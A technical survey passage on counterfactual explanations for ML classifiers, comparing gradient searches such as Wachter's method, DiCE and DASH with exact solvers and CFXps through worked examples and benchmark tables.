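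A larger λ brings the point closer to the boundary, but no finite λ reaches it, because the final score is −1/(1 + 5λ). This is −0.02 for λ = 10 and −0.002 for λ = 100. Aiming slightly past the boundary solves the problem. With a target score of 0.1, any λ above 2 gives a point in class 1. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods of this kind do not guarantee a change of class, because they penalise a wrong prediction rather than forbid it.

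As λ grows, the result approaches (0.9, 1.2), the closest point in class 1 by L2 distance. With L1 distance, it approaches (1, 1) instead. One unit of x1 adds 2 to the score and one unit of x2 adds only 1, but both add the same amount to the L1 distance, so that distance is smallest when only x1 changes. The L2 distance is smallest when the change is split between both features.

| Example | Features changed | L1 distance | L2 distance | Class 1 for every x2? |
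|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.2) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.447 | No |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| (1.5, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The last example, (1.5, 1), comes from the rule "if x1 ≥ 1.5, the class is 1", which is exact because 2 × 1.5 is already 3 when x2 is 0. It requires twice as large a move as (1, 1), but it stays in class 1 whatever the value of x2, while (1, 1) drops back into class 0 if x2 falls at all. As a CFXp, (1.5, 1) therefore has an empty support, while (1, 1) needs x2 in its support.

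### Several points at once, and things that are missing

DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, searches for several counterfactuals at once. According to Pal and colleagues, it adds a diversity term to the prediction loss and the distance. In the worked case, the points (1, 1) and (1.01, 1) would give practically the same advice. The points (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) offer a choice, since one raises x1 and the other raises x2. By L1, (0.5, 2) is twice as far away as (1, 1), so whether the search accepts it depends on the weight of the diversity term.

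Listing all the contrastive explanations would also find both options, {x1} and {x2}, and prove that there are no others. DiCE can't prove that its list is complete, but it can return several points that change the same features by different amounts. Contrastive explanations don't distinguish between such points.

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) developed the contrastive explanation method in *Explanations based on the Missing*. It explains a prediction by what is present in the input and what is absent. A pertinent positive is a small part of the input that is enough on its own to produce the class. A pertinent negative is something absent that would change the class if it were present. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. For an image of a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was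 a short horizontal line at the top, which would have changed the prediction to 5.

To find a pertinent negative, the method looks for an addition δ to the instance v that minimises

c · max(s_old(v + δ) − s_new(v + δ), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖v + δ − AE(v + δ)‖₂²

Here s_old is the score of the original class and s_new is the highest score of any other class. The first term falls until the new class leads by κ and then stays flat. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit the number of pixels it uses. The last term penalises unusual images, using AE(v + δ), an autoencoder's reconstruction of the changed image.

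The solver, FISTA, sets very small changes to exactly zero after each gradient step, which removes those pixels from the explanation. Dhurandhar and colleagues left out the autoencoder for two of their three datasets. They had too few brain scans to train one, and they considered every allowed combination of values in a company's invoices reasonable.

A pertinent positive is a part δ of the input that keeps the class the same when everything else is made blank. This guarantee is much weaker than that of a sufficient reason, because it covers only one setting of the other features. In the exclusive-or classifier, {x1} is a pertinent positive for the instance (1, 0), since x1 = 1 with x2 blank gives class 1. It isn't a sufficient reason, because x2 = 1 would change the class.

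*GRACE* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) limits the number of features that may change. It ranks the features, for example by gradient, and drops those that largely repeat another. It then tries to cross the decision boundary by changing the first feature alone, then the first two, and so on up to a maximum. After each step it moves the values back into their permitted ranges, so that an age, for example, stays a positive whole number. In one example, lowering an email's figure for its longest runs of capital letters from 158 to 1 was enough to change the prediction from spam to not spam. In a user study, people's decisions were up to 60% more accurate with these explanations than with LIME's.

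### Why a tree gives no direction

If a decision tree with a single test, x1 ≥ 1.5, replaces the linear classifier, a small change to either feature at (0.5, 1) doesn't change the output. The prediction loss therefore has zero slope, and multiplying it by a larger λ doesn't change that, so the search never leaves the instance. If the search starts from a random point in class 1 instead, the distance term pulls it back across the threshold towards the instance, because the slope of the prediction loss is zero right up to the jump at the threshold. An ensemble has more thresholds, but its output is just as flat between them.

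FOCUS replaces the trees with a smooth approximation and follows its gradient. *CONFEX* compares it with an exact MILP solver on random forests of five trees, trained on California housing data. The average distance between the original input and the counterfactual was 0.09 for FOCUS and 0.01 for the solver.

An exact solver can use the thresholds directly. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine et al., 2026) does this with constraint programming, in which a solver chooses each variable's value from a finite list. One variable per feature selects an interval between two neighbouring thresholds, and one yes/no variable per leaf records whether the input reaches that leaf. The constraints require the input to reach exactly one leaf in each tree and the ensemble to predict the target class.

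In tests by Khouna and colleagues on random forests with 100 trees and up to five levels per tree, the median time to find the closest counterfactual and prove that nothing is closer ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets. An older MILP method took 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. The tests did not include a gradient method, but the paper cites studies in which heuristics for tree ensembles returned changes more than ten times as large as necessary.

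### CFXps against three methods that return points

Ignatiev and colleagues also compared CFXps with DiCE, Growing Spheres and Wachter's method. They used the same 3,755 predictions as in their other experiments and the same two kinds of model, XGBoost tree ensembles and small ReLU networks. Each method had to return one point in another class, and the researchers checked every point by running the model on it.

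Growing Spheres, by Laugel and colleagues, searches without gradients. It samples points in rings around the instance, moving outwards until one of them is in another class. It then tries to set features back to their original values while keeping the point in the new class. In these tests it sampled 2,000 points per ring.

Ignatiev and colleagues ran DiCE in its random mode, which doesn't use gradients, with 1,000 samples on both the neural networks and XGBoost. For Wachter's method, they used the mlxtend library and do not name its optimiser. Gradients would have been useless on XGBoost. The study therefore compares against popular counterfactual tools and does not provide evidence about gradient search in particular.

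| Model | Method | Verified points | Features changed (mean / median) | Seconds (mean / median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | CFXp | 100% | 2.0 / 1 | 2.10 / 0.50 |
| XGBoost | DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 / 2 | 0.48 / 0.21 |
| XGBoost | Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 / 3 | 5.52 / 3.43 |
| XGBoost | Wachter | 92.2% | 20.6 / 16 | 41.13 / 23.99 |
| ReLU | CFXp | 100% | 2.1 / 1 | 0.31 / 0.08 |
| ReLU | DiCE | 100% | 2.1 / 2 | 0.41 / 0.20 |
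| ReLU | Growing Spheres | 98.3% | 9.8 / 9 | 27.55 / 11.33 |
| ReLU | Wachter | 89.4% | 20.1 / 15 | 4.16 / 2.59 |

DiCE is the serious competitor to the CFXp algorithm. It was about four times as fast on XGBoost, though a little slower on the networks, and it changed almost as few features. CFXps changed no more features than DiCE in 87% of cases on XGBoost and 80% on the networks, but on some datasets DiCE changed clearly fewer. On the DNA dataset "promoters", DiCE changed an average of 4.2 features for the neural network, compared with 6.1 for CFXps. A CFXp contains no unnecessary change, but a different and smaller set of changes may exist.

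Wachter's method looks worse in the table than it probably is. It minimises L1 distance rather than the number of changes, and the study does not compare the sizes of the changes. It also had to run once for each of the other classes at each of five values of λ, or 50 times for a dataset with 11 classes. DiCE had to search for every class too, whereas CFXps and Growing Spheres could accept any other class. The dataset "threeOf9" accounted for about half of the failures of Wachter's method on the networks and nearly two-thirds on XGBoost. Without it, the success rates would be 94% and 97%.

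The counterfactuals from Wachter's method are hard to use as advice because they change many features that the model ignores. The XGBoost model for "promoters" uses only one of 58 features, yet the method changed 41 of them on average. The search started from random cases in the target class, which differ from the instance on many features, and only the distance term moves the ignored features back toward the instance's values.

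In another test, Ignatiev and colleagues measured how common such unnecessary changes are. They computed a sufficient reason for each returned point and checked whether it contained all the changed features. For example, suppose a method explains (1, 0, 0) in the classifier (x1 AND x2) OR x3 by returning (1, 1, 1). The sufficient reason {x3} omits x2, so switching x2 was unnecessary.

| Method | XGBoost: reason omits a changed feature | ReLU: reason omits a changed feature |
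|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 22.6% | 9.2% |
| Growing Spheres | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Wachter | 99.2% | 82.6% |

Each figure is a lower bound, because a point can have several sufficient reasons and the researchers computed only one. The share is zero for CFXps by construction. When DiCE's reasons omitted any changed features, they omitted about 40% of them on average.

The networks were tiny, with between 273 and 1,121 trainable parameters. The CFXp algorithm was the fastest of the four methods at this size, but this is little evidence of how the methods would compare on larger networks.

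### Gradient search against exact solvers

*CONFEX* compares a gradient-based version of Wachter's method with an exact MILP solver on the same neural networks with 50 hidden units. The solver searches for the closest valid point by L1 distance. Plausibility is the local outlier factor, where higher is better. Sensitivity is how far the counterfactual moves when the instance moves slightly, divided by the original distance between the instance and the counterfactual, so lower is better.

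| Dataset | Method | Distance | Plausibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian housing | Exact solver | 0.02 | 0.38 | 4.18 |
| Californian housing | Wachter | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| German credit | Exact solver | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| German credit | Wachter | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.025 |

On the housing data, the gradient search made changes about four times as large as the smallest possible. Its counterfactuals were much more stable than the solver's, but part of that difference comes from how sensitivity is calculated. Sensitivity divides by the distance, so a few instances that lie almost on the boundary can greatly raise the solver's average.

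On the credit data, the gradient search seems to find smaller changes on average than the exact minimum, which should be impossible. *CONFEX* attributes this to only 84% of the search's points being valid. The averages exclude invalid points, but the missing 16% could explain the whole gap only if their smallest changes averaged more than 8. More of the gap probably comes from the solver having to respect the coding of categorical and ordinal features, since a search that can stop between two categories has an easier task.

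The largest recent test comes from Pal and colleagues, who developed DASH, a gradient method that goes well beyond Wachter's. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and within one piece the score and gradient determine the exact distance to the boundary. In the worked case, the score is 1 short of the boundary and the gradient is (2, 1), so DASH could calculate the counterfactual in one step, giving (0.9, 1.2) for L2 or (1, 1) for L1. In a real network, the next piece may slope differently, so DASH keeps up to 16 promising points, tries both single-feature changes and jumps along the gradient, and repeats this up to ten times. Every point it considers must meet the constraints on which features may change and how.

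The comparison covered 9,000 searches on four tabular datasets, with networks of 2 to 32 layers and three distance measures. The smallest change was not always known, so the reference was the best valid point that any of the heuristics found. DASH came within 5% of this reference in 94.6% of cases, with a median time of 0.06 seconds. The next best method overall, PGD-bisect, follows the gradient across the boundary and then repeatedly halves the remaining distance. It returned a valid point in 93.6% of cases but came within 5% of the reference in only 41.1%.

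Exact solvers had 60 seconds per search and ran only on networks with up to eight layers. They found a change and proved it was the smallest possible in 3,448 of these 5,400 searches. In those cases DASH always returned a valid point, and the size of its change was within 5% of the minimum in 99.0% of cases for L1 and 95.9% for L2. A good gradient method can therefore get very close to the optimum in much less time, although DASH's developers ran this comparison and the cases that the solvers couldn't finish may be harder.

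DeepFool and FAB, two methods designed for adversarial attacks, mostly returned points that had the right class but broke the constraints. An attack on an image classifier needs only simple limits on each pixel, but advice to a loan applicant must also keep some features fixed.

Numerical methods can be slow. In *CEL* (2026), a benchmark library, the slowest method took 474.4 seconds on average, about 40 times as long as the fastest. None of these benchmarks includes CFXps, so modern gradient methods have yet to be tested directly against explanations that guarantee a whole region.

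### How hard the smallest change is to find

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the smallest change, as in the worked case. The search is also easy for a single decision tree. We can go through the leaves that predict the other class, move each feature that violates a leaf's conditions just past its threshold, and keep the closest result. The work grows only in proportion to the number of leaves and features.

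An ensemble is much harder because the input has to land in one leaf of every tree at once. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, though the thresholds make most of them impossible. For ReLU networks, Pal and colleagues cite proofs that finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Gradient search is fast because it doesn't guarantee finding the closest counterfactual, or any counterfactual. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* warns that such methods may find no feasible counterfactual even when one exists. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that there is none, whereas a solver can prove that no permitted change would alter the prediction.

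A solver can be useful even if it doesn't finish. Pal and colleagues note that after finding a valid point, solvers can spend much of their time proving that a point is the closest. The constraint programming method of Khouna and colleagues can stop early and return its best point so far, along with a limit on how much closer the closest valid point could be.

The best argument for gradient-based search is still that it can handle larger networks. Pal and colleagues also tested a network with more than 100,000 parameters, trained on gene activity in single cells, and did not attempt exact search on it. They report that the largest networks in earlier scaling experiments with exact solvers had about 18,000 parameters. On the gene data, PGD-bisect came within 5% of the best known point in every case for L2. DASH, the best gradient method on the loan data, did so in about 70 to 76% of cases.

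### Images, text and adversarial noise

Unlike a tabular feature such as income, a single pixel means nothing to the person reading the explanation, and when there are many pixels, the smallest change that alters the class can be invisible. Suppose a classifier adds up the brightness of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and the total falls 1 short of the threshold. Making every pixel brighter by 1/784 changes the class, but no one would see the difference. This is the closest counterfactual by L2 distance. By L1 distance, it is exactly as close as turning one pixel from black to white, which would not explain much either.

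Wachter and colleagues recognised in 2017 that tiny changes to a photograph can give it a completely different label, apparently because the new image lies just outside the space of real images. In their view, whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. They concluded that the space of real images needs more research before counterfactuals can reliably explain predictions about images.

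The objective causes adversarial noise, though gradient search often gets the blame. An exact solver that minimised L2 distance over the 784 pixels would return the same invisible change, along with a proof that no closer counterfactual exists. The housing results in *CONFEX* are consistent with this, as the exact solver's points were closer than Wachter's but slightly less plausible. Sufficient reasons for large image networks have a related limitation, because they hold only for changes too small to see.

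Both approaches can take plausibility into account. The contrastive explanation method uses an autoencoder term that penalises unusual images but does not exclude them. Khouna and colleagues use an isolation forest, a set of random trees that identifies outliers by how quickly the trees separate them from the other data. The solver can include the forest as a strict constraint because it consists of trees. Without the constraint, between 18% and 96% of the closest counterfactuals were plausible by this test, depending on the dataset. With it, all of them were, and the median time rose to between 9 and 43 seconds. An isolation forest suits tables better than photographs, where an unusual pattern across many pixels is harder to detect one feature at a time.

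Text has a different problem, because there is no point between two words for a small step to reach. Wachter and colleagues mention a method by Martens and Provost that removes words from a web page until the classifier no longer labels it "adult". Choosing which words to remove is a search through combinations, much like the search for a contrastive explanation. The method can't suggest words to add, and Wachter and colleagues doubt that it could easily be extended to do so.

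### Access to the model, and combining the methods

The program that searches for a counterfactual needs the model's gradients, so the bank normally has to run it. When Wachter and colleagues describe explanations "without opening the black box", they mean that the applicant doesn't have to understand the model. An outsider who can only submit applications could estimate the gradients by changing one feature at a time, but this takes 61 queries per step for 60 features and reveals nothing if the model is a tree. A reasoner needs even more access than gradient-based search because it has to encode every weight or threshold. Growing Spheres, DiCE's random mode, LORE and T-CREx need only the model's predictions.

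A bank with full access can combine the two methods, using a fast search to find a point and a reasoner to check how far the prediction holds around it. Ignatiev and colleagues tried this with DiCE. On XGBoost, finding a point with DiCE and then a sufficient reason for it took 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.1 seconds for a CFXp, and left almost as many features free (57.3% against 58.3%). On the networks, the combination was slower, at 0.66 seconds against 0.39 for CFXps with improved witnesses, and the share of free features was again nearly the same.

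The weakness of the combination is that the advice still includes changes by DiCE that the sufficient reason shows are unnecessary. A program could afterwards restore the original value of every changed feature that the sufficient reason omits. The sufficient reason guarantees that this would not alter the new class.
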